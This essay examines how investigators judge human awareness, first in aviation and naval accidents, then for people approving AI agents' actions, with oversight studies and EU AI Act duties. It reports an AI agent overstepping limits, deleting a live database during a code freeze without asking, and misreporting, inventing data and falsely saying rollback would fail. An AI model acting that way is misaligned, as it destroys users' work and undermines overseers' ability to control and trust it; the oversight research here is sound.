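Dekker gives two examples of the phrase in legal use. In a Canadian criminal case, prosecutors argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and had therefore been criminally negligent in an accident that killed two people. A British coroner investigated the deaths of three soldiers who were killed by a bomb from an American jet in Afghanistan in 2007. The coroner found that the aircrew had lost situational awareness and were looking at the wrong village.

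The second half of the coroner's finding, that the crew were looking at the wrong village, is much more useful than the first. It is a definite claim, which radio calls, cockpit video and target coordinates might confirm or refute. The first half adds only the suggestion of a failing.

The problem with the Canadian prosecutors' "therefore" is that being unaware of something is a state of mind, while negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. To infer negligence from unawareness, a court needs to know whether a careful operator would have noticed. Dekker argues that the term "situation awareness" hides this step, because people now treat having it as part of the duty of care. He imagines a lawyer who gets a doctor to agree that accurate situation awareness is essential to good treatment, then asks whether the doctor knew that a drug combination had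 harmed the patient 18 years earlier in another state. The doctor did not, and looks negligent, though nobody has asked how the doctor could have found out.

Salmon and colleagues rewrote the scene so that the doctor replies that the information was somewhere in the system but never arrived. The lawyer gives up and calls 14 more witnesses, from the software designer to the chief executive. This defence is better only because it brings back the question of whether the doctor could have known. A doctor who ignored a warning on the screen could give the same answer.

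Dekker also accuses the NTSB of circular reasoning about an accident at Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006, in which a regional jet tried to take off from the wrong runway, which was half as long as the right one, and 49 people died. His criticism is only partly fair. The NTSB named the pilots' off-topic conversation while taxiing as a contributing factor, and said it had resulted in a loss of positional awareness. The conversation is on the cockpit voice recording, so there is evidence for this explanation besides the crash itself. The first officer can also be heard remarking during the takeoff run that it was "weird with no lights". He had noticed the dark runway (level 1) but had not realized what it meant (level 2). However, we cannot tell from the recording whether the pilots would have found the right runway if they had kept quiet.

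His strongest case is a collision between two US Navy F/A-18 fighters over the western Pacific in September 2014. One pilot, Lieutenant Nathan Poloski, was never found, and neither were the aircraft. A vice admiral concluded that Poloski should have exercised more situational awareness by looking outside as well as at his instruments. According to HindSight, Poloski's aunt, a retired trial lawyer, objected that the Navy had examined neither jet and had not released their maintenance records. A collision is good evidence that a pilot did not see the other aircraft in time, but it is not evidence of where he was looking or whether he could have seen it if he had looked up.

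### The USS Gettysburg

Ten years later the Navy used the phrase again. Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was guarding the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea when it mistook two of the carrier's F/A-18s, which were coming in to land, for anti-ship missiles launched by Yemen's Houthi forces. It fired missiles at both jets. The first missile destroyed one jet just after its crew had ejected, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other.

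The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation report in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the ship's captain "had low situational awareness" and that his team in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship, could not help him regain it. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), the report placed most of the blame on the captain and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent."

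Two systems should have shown that the jets were friendly. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) sends a signal that friendly aircraft answer with a code, and Link 16 is a data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes findings that both had failed repeatedly, and reports that the sailors on duty did not know the IFF was not working. The Washington Times (2025) adds that the watch had changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators had not learned of the fault. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts.

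Other facts supported the same conclusion. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had limited its own radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored full coverage only shortly before firing. Some radio messages about returning aircraft went unacknowledged, and people on the Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The Houthis had responded to American air strikes with drones and missiles sooner than expected, so the crew had good reason to expect more attacks.

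For the crew, both independent evidence and a mechanism support the label. The "unknown" tags and the unacknowledged messages existed before anyone fired, so they would have been evidence of a mistaken picture even if the captain had held his fire. The mechanism was a fault that nobody passed on at the change of watch, which made friendly aircraft look unidentified to people who thought no friendly aircraft were left in the sky. The investigators' phrase for part of this, "expectation and false belief", is more informative than "low situational awareness" because it refers to a specific belief, that IFF and Link 16 were working.

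The evidence about the captain is thinner. He told investigators that he had been surprised when commanders reassigned strike jets to defend the ships that evening, and he had called his superiors to voice concern. So he knew that more friendly jets than planned were flying in the area he was defending. The most important thing to establish about his awareness is whether he later believed they had all landed and, if so, who told him. The Navy redacted many of the report's conclusions, and the word "low" doesn't specify any fact he had wrong or when he lost track of it.

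The investigators' standard is also doubtful because it tests what information was available rather than what the captain could have observed. The War Zone quotes them as judging the decision wrong given "the totality of information available" to him, and The Washington Times mentions "multiple data points" that should have marked the jets as friendly. To judge the captain, investigators would need to say which of those data points had reached him, how much else was competing for his attention, and how long he had to weigh them.

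Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes another finding that shows the difference. Sailors on watch across the carrier group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". That may well be true of the group, but it doesn't show that any one person had enough information, since the captain of the cruiser could not use information on board the carrier until somebody passed it on. The distributed view fits this case better than it fits Kerang, because here the information demonstrably existed and was not passed on.

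There was also little time to stop the firing. Air Force Times reports that the carrier group's battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Both missiles had been fired by about the end of the first minute. An immediate order might have saved the second crew from a near miss, but the rest of the delay made no difference to either jet.

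The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists different causes: too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" (colleagues speaking up firmly when something looks wrong) and poor cohesion across the group. It mentions neither the captain's awareness nor the faulty equipment. Joint training had been thin, since the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. But officials told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million on correcting deficiencies in its ships' combat systems. A reader who knew only that the captain had low situational awareness would not know that equipment needed repair.

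The best way to test the judgment on the captain is to compare his decision with those made on those other ships. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting in the region. The Navy could find out how often the same fault had made friendly aircraft look unknown, and what other captains did when it happened. If they usually held fire until someone had checked by radio, his decision would look unusual regardless of its result.

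### When the label is informative

"Loss of situation awareness" is most useful as a heading for findings that investigators have already made on other grounds. The findings under it need to meet several conditions:

- They name a particular fact and a time, and the fact was true then, whatever happened afterwards.
- Some evidence of what the operator believed does not depend on the error, such as a remark, an entry in a system or an earlier action.
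- The fact was observable to the operator, not merely available. Otherwise the finding is about the equipment or the people who withheld the information.
- The explanation for the gap would have left other traces, and investigators looked for them.

The next table applies these conditions to four of the cases.

| Case | Fact missed | Evidence of belief apart from the error | Could the operator have noticed? | Explanation |
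|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexington, 2006 | The aircraft was on the short runway | Remark about the missing lights | Yes; one pilot noticed a cue | Off-topic talk, which was recorded, though its effect was not |
| Kerang, 2007 | A train was coming | Little beyond the driver's own account | Disputed | Seven years without meeting a train |
| F/A-18 collision, 2014 | Another jet was close | None in the admiral's conclusion | Not established | Relying on instruments, which nobody could check |
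| Gettysburg, 2024 | The contacts were friendly jets | "Unknown" tags; belief that the jets had landed | Not established for the captain | IFF fault not passed on at the change of watch |

Dekker thinks that investigators who do this work will find they no longer need the term, and for a single accident he is mostly right. "The new watch did not know that the IFF had failed" is a complete finding. Researchers still need a general term to compare accidents on a cruiser and a drilling rig, or to learn whether handovers lose more information than bad displays do. They can make such comparisons only if the original investigators recorded who believed what, and on what evidence. If investigators record only that a captain's awareness was low, a coder can count the case but cannot tell where it belongs in Endsley's taxonomy.

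## What the records of an AI system's overseer can show

People who oversee AI systems mostly work at computers that log what they do, but the logs mostly record clicks. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands and sending messages. Many agents stop before a risky step and ask a person to approve it. If the step was a mistake, the log shows that someone pressed "approve", but investigators still have to work out what that person understood at the time.

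### What the log contains

The details vary from system to system, but these are the usual records:

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The output or request sent to the overseer | The text was available | Whether it was in view, and whether anyone read it |
| Approval or rejection | What the overseer decided, and when | Why |
| Response time | The most time the overseer can have spent on the request | Whether they spent it reading |
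| Edits | The overseer took in the part they changed | Whether they took in the rest |
| Interruptions and takeovers | The overseer wanted the system to stop | What they had noticed |

An edit that corrects an error is usually the best evidence of awareness in the log, much as a remark naming an alarm is the best evidence on a cockpit voice recording. But overseers can leave only the evidence their software allows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how existing tools ask for approval. Some let users change an action before approving it, and some let them attach comments. An overseer whose tool offers only "yes" and "no" can do neither, however closely they read.

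The log usually doesn't record what was on the screen, what the overseer read, or what they expected to happen, all of which investigators would want to know. Researchers are building tools that record more. *FlightRecorder* (Dick, Bliem and colleagues, 2026) presents one that traces in fine detail how programmers work with AI assistants. A screen recording would show what was displayed, and eye tracking would show where the overseer looked, though with the same limits as in cars.

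A complete record of what was on the screen may show that the overseer had little information to base a decision on. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, and finds that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. The prompts showed the command to be run but not what it would do to the files. One example is a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that script, and the prompt doesn't show that code.

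Expectation is the hardest of the three to recover, but it is easier to recover for overseers of AI agents than for pilots, because overseers give their instructions in writing. If an overseer told an agent not to touch a database an hour before the agent erased it, the dated instruction is evidence of what the overseer wanted and probably of what they expected.

### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve commands without reviewing each one. That is probably true, but the two percentages are weak evidence for it. A user can reject a safe plan because they would rather do the task another way, whereas a request to run a routine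 test gives them little to object to.

Many actions run without anyone being asked to approve them. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent approve everything itself in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in over 40% of sessions, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had apparently stopped checking each step and begun watching for trouble instead. A log of approvals would show that they had stopped checking each step, but not that they were still watching.

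Turning off the prompts can lead to damaged files. In the collection of file-damage reports, 80 of the 290 involved users who had approved actions automatically. We can't tell from this how risky the habit is, because the researchers collected only cases where something went wrong, and we don't know how many people did the same without losing anything.

Review of finished work is patchy too. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked at 230 sets of code changes that agents had written and projects had accepted in May and June 2026. For 44.3% of them, the project's records listed no human reviewer. The sample is small. The person who gave the agent its task may also have read the code before submitting it, and a listed reviewer may have approved the changes without reading them.

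*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness and pressure to deliver rather than what users want. Some participants also described agents that stayed inside the folder they were allowed to use but did more there than anyone had asked. The log of such a session would contain a valid permission for everything the agent did, but it would not show that the overseer had expected any of it.

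### Two hundred approvals in a row

Suppose an overseer approved 200 requests in a row before an incident. Whether this proves that they were not paying attention depends on how many of the requests were faulty.

If one action in 1,000 is faulty, and faults occur independently of each other, a perfect overseer who rejects every fault and nothing else approves 200 in a row whenever none of the 200 is faulty. The probability of that is:

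0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

Someone who approves everything without looking is certain to produce the same log. A careless overseer is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely as a perfect one to produce it. An investigator who had thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put the chance of carelessness at 55%. The log would need about 3,000 approvals in a row before a perfect overseer's chance of producing it fell to 5%.

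Comparing the run with other users' records can make it look more unusual than it is. If each request had an independent 3% chance of rejection, the average rate for Claude Code, only about one in 440 runs of 200 requests would contain no rejections. But people reject requests for many reasons besides danger, and rejections probably cluster in particular users and tasks. An unbroken run of approvals suggests that this overseer was less fussy than most or had an easier task, but it is weak evidence of whether they would have caught a dangerous command.

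The approval of the faulty action is more informative, because a perfect overseer would have rejected the action. But the approval alone does not show whether the overseer failed to read the request, misunderstood it, or understood the risk and accepted it. Even careful overseers miss some faults, so to judge a single miss, investigators need to know how often a careful person would have missed the same fault.

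### What response times can rule out

Response times are better evidence, but mainly of what an overseer did not read. Suppose an overseer approved a 600-word report from an AI system four seconds after receiving it. At 240 words a minute, about average for an adult reading non-fiction, they could have read about 16 words in that time, and the whole report would have taken two and a half minutes. Even at three times that speed, they could have read only 48 words. If they later say that they read the report before approving it, their claim is inconsistent with the log.

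Before relying on this calculation, investigators have to check that the clock started when the text appeared and that the overseer had not seen the text earlier, for instance while the system was still writing it. The calculation refutes only the claim that the overseer read the whole report. If the decision depended only on one figure in the first line, four seconds were enough to see it.

Response times can show that an overseer did not know something, but not that they did. An overseer who took ten minutes may have studied the report or been away from the desk. Short requests are also a problem. A person can read "python3 setup.py" in half a second, so approving it after four seconds looks like enough time, even though they would have had to open the script to find out what the command does.

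Sometimes the employer sets the pace. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had four groups of three psychologists or computer scientists check an AI system's grading of student tests. Each person had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, which left under 15 seconds to read each answer, compare it with a sample solution and decide whether the marks were right.

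Many participants tried to check every answer even though the schedule didn't allow it, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others concentrated on borderline cases or tried to work out where the AI was weak. The study involved only 12 people in workshops about interface design, so it can't show which approach catches more errors. It does show that an overseer whose log contains mostly skipped answers could easily have been working sensibly, by using the time to examine the doubtful ones. An investigator who looked only at the skipped answers would be holding the overseer to a standard that the schedule made impossible to meet.

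### Planting faults in advance

An organization that wants better evidence has to collect it before an incident. The most direct way is to mix faulty requests with real ones and see whether the overseer rejects them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this test for any agent whose operator claims that a human approves its actions, with software that blocks the test actions before they can do harm. It also recommends collecting approval times, edit and rejection rates, samples of review quality, and a record of whether the prompt showed the action's consequences. If the approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy gives it.

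The results need two numbers. A hit is a planted fault that the overseer rejects, and a false alarm is a sound action that they reject. Suppose an overseer rejects 16 of 20 planted faults and 5 of 100 sound actions. The hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate 5%. Researchers combine them into a measure of sensitivity called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.84 − (−1.64) ≈ 2.5

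Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the overseer cannot tell faults from sound actions. For example, an overseer who catches half the faults but also rejects half the sound actions has a d′ of 0. A count of correct decisions would be misleading, because an overseer who approved everything would be right 83% of the time in this test and 99.9% of the time in real work with one fault in 1,000.

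The d′ score of 2.5 is imprecise because the test included only 20 planted faults. The true hit rate could reasonably lie between about 56% and 94%, and that uncertainty alone puts d′ between roughly 1.8 and 3.2. Faults are also far more common in the test than in real work, and an overseer who meets one in every six requests has much more reason to stay alert than one who meets one in a thousand.

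The score is still useful after an incident. This overseer misses about one fault in five even when they are known to be doing well, so a single miss is weak evidence of carelessness. At their false-alarm rate, they would also reject about 50 sound actions in a set of 1,000 real actions containing one fault, so many rejections in a log don't prove good judgment.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment that compares three ways of controlling an agent: a person approving each action, rules that the user writes beforehand, and automated review. It measures both how often each method blocks actions that go too far and how often the agent still completes the actions it needs to. The second measure is necessary because a user who refused every action would score perfectly on the first. The prompts describe the action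 without recommending approval, which removes one reason for clicking "yes" that is unrelated to the action.

### A test with 1,053 people

The largest recent test of this kind is Anthropic's. A research firm hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. They worked in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it was harmless.

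Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. About 17% rejected it early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

With this many people, chance can't explain the low overall rate. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they may well have been less careful than someone whose files were at stake. Anthropic published the result to support its decision to replace most permission prompts with an automated check, which gave it an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The decline over a session fits the idea that people get used to approving prompts. However, the company does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so the testers who saw it late may have differed from the rest in other ways.

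Anthropic doesn't report the testers' false-alarm rate, so their sensitivity (d′) is unknown. If they rejected 3% of safe prompts, as ordinary users do, their d′ would be about 0.8. If they rejected 13.6% of safe prompts, the same rate as for the dangerous command, their d′ would be 0, and the 143 who caught the command would have done so by chance.

Investigators can also learn almost nothing about any one tester from the test, because each saw only one dangerous command. They can use it as a comparison. If an overseer approves a destructive command after an hour of harmless ones, the test result suggests that many others would have done the same, which is what the substitution test is meant to establish. The result does not make the approval good oversight, but it does suggest that the company was relying on a check that rarely works.

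### Asking during the work

Planted faults show whether an overseer reacts to a problem, but not what they understand the rest of the time. To assess that understanding, an organization could adapt SAGAT, the method of freezing a simulation and asking questions. Before a request goes through, the software could occasionally hide the screen and ask the overseer which files the action will change, what the changes are for, and what the agent will do next. These questions correspond to the three levels of awareness.

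The correct answer is easier to obtain for an AI agent than for an aircraft, at least for the first question, because the software can run the command on a copy of the files and compare the result with the overseer's answer. The overseer's prediction of what the agent will do next is harder to score, since the same agent may act differently when it repeats a task.

An overseer who expects to be asked about files will start looking at them. This may benefit an employer, but it means the scores describe people who know they will be questioned.

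### The Dagstuhl framework

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, March 2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, the idea behind hits and false alarms. The overseer collects cues until there is enough evidence to step in. This framework came from a summer 2025 meeting on human oversight of AI at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, which brought together researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law.

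Monitoring can succeed only under three conditions:

- Availability: the overseer has access to the relevant information in time.
- Detection: they can notice it, given the display, the time and their training.
- Interpretation: they understand what it implies about the risk.

The first two conditions correspond closely to the difference between available and observable data, and the third corresponds to comprehension (level 2). Intervening also requires that the overseer is able to act, which takes authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation, and that a useful action is possible.

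The framework also divides oversight into three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist provides real-time oversight by correcting the AI's report on one patient, a developer watches whether its accuracy declines over many patients, and a compliance officer checks that the hospital meets its legal and contractual obligations. This division helps investigators because some faults can't be seen in a single case. A radiologist reading one scan at a time can't be expected to discover that the system has become slightly worse for one group of patients.

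Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for documenting who oversees what, which signals they get, how they decide and how they record their reasons. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, filling it in revealed that two people were formally in charge of oversight and that each might leave it to the other. Investigators often lack a statement from before the incident of what the overseer was supposed to notice, and a completed template would give them one.

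The records would not tell investigators whether the overseer noticed the problem. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That definition makes sense for a system that handles thousands of cases, but using it to judge one person after one accident would invite outcome bias. They also list how to evaluate oversight as an open problem, and warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so.

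### The Replit database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application by giving plain-English instructions to an AI agent made by Replit. He described the experiment day by day on social media. On about the ninth day, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission.

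Lemkin's instruction is good evidence of what he expected, because he gave it before the deletion and had no reason to invent it. By his account, the agent did not ask before it ran the command, so an approval log would have had no entry for the deletion and would not have shown whether he was paying attention.

His knowledge of what had happened came largely from the agent. When he questioned it, the agent admitted deleting the data and wrote that it had panicked after seeing empty results from the database. It also told him that rolling the system back to an earlier state would not restore the data. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

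The agent's confession was correct that the data was gone, but its explanation is very weak evidence of the cause. A language model asked why it did something produces a plausible answer whether or not that answer describes what caused the action, much as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment did. To find the cause, investigators would need the commands the agent ran, the results it received and the database's records.

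Lemkin was in an unusually weak position for an overseer because he relied on the agent both to do the work and to report on it. He could have understood everything on his screen and still have been wrong about the state of his database. The pilots of flight 447 could at least compare their false speed readings with other instruments.

It is debatable how much of that was his own doing. He had already complained that the agent was inventing data and misreporting test results, so he had reason to check its claims against another source and to back up anything he needed separately. But Replit was selling the product to people who were not programmers and would have had trouble checking a database themselves. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would separate development databases from production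 ones and add a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything.

Those changes did not require finding out what Lemkin had been aware of, because a separate database protects users whether or not they are paying attention.

### The Lake Erie collision

At about 7:12 p.m. on 10 August 2024, a 45-foot recreational boat traveling at about 20 knots hit an uncrewed research boat floating on Lake Erie, a few miles off Monroe, Michigan. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) owned the research boat, which was less than 16 feet long, and was using it to collect water samples. The collision destroyed the research boat and slightly injured the man at the helm of the recreational boat. According to *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026), he never saw what he hit.

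The research boat was under automatic control rather than AI, in a mode called "adapted hold" that returned it to a set position whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. A remote pilot was supervising it. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026) reports that the pilot was working from home and that the boat's navigation cameras and video recording were switched off.

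The NTSB published its findings in October 2026. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the agency judged the monitoring passive and insufficient for the conditions, and concluded that the boat had in effect lacked a proper lookout. The boat could not assess nearby traffic by itself or get out of the way.

NOAA said soon after the collision that someone checked the uncrewed vessel remotely every 20 minutes, according to Marine Industry News' *Collision between a boat and uncrewed vessel raises safety concerns*. A boat approaching at 20 knots would cover the last nautical mile in three minutes. If the cameras had been on and the pilot could have recognized the boat from a nautical mile away, a pilot who made every check would still have had only a 15% chance of seeing it before it arrived.

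With the cameras off, even a well-timed check would probably not have revealed the approaching boat. The recreational boat was not using the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which vessels can broadcast their positions to each other by radio, and none of the published accounts mentions another sensor that could have shown it to the pilot. A pilot who looked at the display at 7:10 would have seen a research boat holding its position as planned. In the Dagstuhl framework, the monitoring failed at availability, so there is no need to ask what the pilot detected or how they interpreted it.

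A log of the checks would have been misleading. It would have suggested good oversight if the pilot had made every check on time, and if they had skipped the last one, the omission would have looked like the cause of the accident, although that check would not have prevented it.

Even a pilot who saw the other boat may not have been able to do much. The research boat had no horn, and Swanson reports that the man at the other boat's helm was not listening to his radio. With enough warning, the pilot might have been able to steer the research boat out of the way. The other boat had little chance of avoiding the collision, because only about a foot of the research boat's hull showed above the water, in waves of about three feet.

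The NTSB made two recommendations to the Coast Guard, three to NOAA and one to the manufacturer. It made none to the pilot, although "passive monitoring" sounds like a criticism of the pilot. In one of its recommendations to NOAA, the NTSB asked the agency to match the remote monitoring to how much the vessel can do by itself and to where and how it is operating. For a boat that cannot detect traffic, that means giving someone on shore a view of the water and the time to watch it.

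## Who is held responsible when a person was meant to oversee the system

The NTSB did not have to decide whether the remote pilot was to blame for the Lake Erie collision, but if the injured man had sued, a court would have had to. Safety investigators and courts often use the same recordings and testimony for different purposes, and what operators expect a court to do affects what they tell investigators.

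### Investigating without blame

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. Under it, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. States must keep the investigation separate from court proceedings. They must not release cockpit voice recordings or witness statements taken by investigators for use outside the investigation, unless a designated authority decides that disclosure matters more than the harm it is likely to do to this investigation and later ones.

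American law has a similar separation. People suing for damages cannot use the NTSB's report and its finding of probable cause as evidence, though they can use the factual reports its investigators write.

Safety investigations and criminal trials treat doubt differently. BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, never determined how the pilot flying Air France flight 447 had interpreted the stall warning. It could still recommend better training and a review of how the warning works, because those changes would help whichever explanation was right. If the pilot had lived and been tried, a criminal court could have convicted him only after ruling out every reasonable explanation consistent with his innocence.

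An operator who admits to having seen a warning and ignored it gives investigators information that no recorder holds, but prosecutors can treat the admission as a confession. There is some evidence that protection makes people more willing to talk. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network, describes a 2001 Danish law that made air traffic controllers' incident reports confidential and shielded those who reported from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the increase cannot be credited to the protection alone. It did not cover accidents, so the figures are a poor guide to what a controller would admit after people had died.

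Keeping cockpit recordings out of court can deprive a trial of its best evidence, which may clear the accused. After an Ansett New Zealand airliner hit a hillside near Palmerston North in 1995, killing four people, the police won access to the cockpit voice recording. Prosecutors charged the captain with manslaughter, and a jury acquitted him in 2001. Pilots who worry about prosecution can still cite cases like this, despite the acquittal.

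Most protection schemes make an exception for gross negligence or deliberate violations. The operator's awareness therefore still matters, because a violation is deliberate only if the operator knew about it.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight of high-risk AI systems in some detail. Some systems count as high-risk because of their use, for instance in hiring, education or policing (Annex III), and others because they are part of a regulated product such as a medical device (Annex I). The Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system and sell it or use it under their own name, from deployers, which use one in their work.

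Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 12 on logs, Article 14 on human oversight and Article 26 on deployers will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2028 to the Annex I products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

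Sources disagree on when Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, starts to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same later dates as for the other duties. The wording supports the earlier date, because the amendments postpone only parts of Chapter III and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed parts include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, and it is hard to see how a regulator could hold anyone to Article 73 before those rules apply. The bank's reading is probably right in practice.

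These articles would not apply to many of the cases in the earlier sections. The Act leaves cars, aircraft and trains mainly to their own legislation, and an agent that edits someone's code is not high-risk unless it is used for one of the listed purposes.

None of the duties falls on the individual employee who oversees the system. Article 14 of the EU AI Act (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*) requires a provider to deliver the system so that overseers "are enabled" to understand it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. A provider can meet this duty even if the overseer understood nothing on the day of the incident, so an overseer's mistake does not prove that the provider broke the law.

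The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Under the AI Act as amended in 2026, companies have a general duty to support their staff's AI literacy but do not have to guarantee any individual's level of it.

Several of these duties still presuppose that somebody understood or knew something:

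| Duty | State of mind it presupposes | What could show it was present | What could show it was out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider enables overseers to understand the system's limits and notice anomalies (Art. 14) | Comprehension of the system | Good results on planted faults | Limits missing from the instructions; a fault visible only across many cases |
| Provider enables overseers to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output (Art. 14) | Awareness of their own bias | Very little; training records show only that someone told them | A schedule with no time to check |
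| Provider enables overseers to interpret output correctly (Art. 14) | Comprehension of one output | A correction, or reasons written at the time | Output displayed without what is needed to judge it |
| Deployer warns the provider and authorities, and stops using the system, if it has reason to think the system poses a risk (Art. 26) | Grounds for suspicion within the organization | Complaints and internal messages | Signs that only the provider could see |
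| Provider reports a serious incident in time (Art. 73) | Knowledge that it happened | Time-stamped tickets and emails | A deployer that kept the incident to itself |

The second row is the weakest. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine this requirement, the difficulty of enforcing it, and the uneven way the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. Even if a regulator could prove that an overseer knew about automation bias, that knowledge might not have helped, just as telling people about hindsight bias did not stop them from showing it.

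The logs that the law requires would also provide little evidence about an overseer. Article 12 requires records that help identify risks and monitor the system. The European Commission's *Article 12* shows that the logs have to identify the people who checked the results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. For those systems, two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. The log would then identify both people, but it would not show whether the second person had looked at the face or only at the first person's answer.

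Deployers have to keep logs for at least six months, but court cases can take much longer. The guilty plea over the Tempe crash came more than five years after the crash, and the Benavides verdict, described below, came after more than six.

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets deadlines for reporting a serious incident, counted from when the provider or, in some cases, the deployer "becomes aware" of it. The general limit is 15 days, but it falls to ten if someone has died and to two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider then investigates its own system, and must tell the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Article 73 has no matching rule to preserve evidence about the overseer, such as a duty to save what was on the screen or take the overseer's statement before anyone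 shows them the logs.

### The moral crumple zone

When a law requires a person to oversee an automated system, that person can be blamed if the oversight fails. Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers, even though the operator had only limited control over the system.

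Two of her cases are flight 447 and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel went out when the system signalled a relief valve to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. The valve's true position was not available from that light, so blaming the operators for misreading it hides a fault in the panel.

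Elish's idea is a useful warning, but investigators have to establish in each case how much the operator could see and do before concluding that the operator is in a crumple zone. Flight 447 fits the idea less neatly because the French appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France, although the pilots had taken much of the public blame for years before that.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and compared them with research on how people work with such systems. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. As a result, he argues, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff.

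Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency went ahead. The AI Act partly does this by placing duties on providers and deployers, but Article 14 does not require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors. Anthropic's test, in which most people approved a dangerous command, is the kind of evidence Green wants beforehand, and it would count heavily against relying on that approval prompt.

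### The case for naming someone

A reasonable reply to both Elish and Green is that if nobody in particular is responsible for checking a system, each person can leave it to the next, as might have happened in Gaube and colleagues' hiring example. They define human oversight as deliberate, so an organization has to assign it explicitly to particular people and train them. A named overseer also has a reason to pay attention, and a person harmed by the system has someone to ask for an explanation.

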